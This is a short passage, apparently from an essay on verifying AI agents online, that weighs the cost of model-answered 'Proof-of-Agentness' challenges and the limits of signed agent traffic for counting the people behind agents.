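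A correct answer shows that a language model took part at that moment. A script can send the question to a model and continue, so the protection again depends on cost. If tokens cost $1 per million, a thousand challenges would cost $1.65, within the range that commercial services charge for solving a thousand ordinary puzzles. That may discourage someone who sends millions of junk messages, but not someone who wants a few hundred accounts.

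Neither signed traffic nor Proof-of-Agentness shows how many people are involved. One person can run a thousand genuine agents, each with a valid signature and a correct answer to every challenge, so a shop that sells scarce tickets would still need to count people. For the shop that sells Maya her shoes, the agent operator's signature might be enough, because the shop can refuse that operator's agents if too many customers complain.
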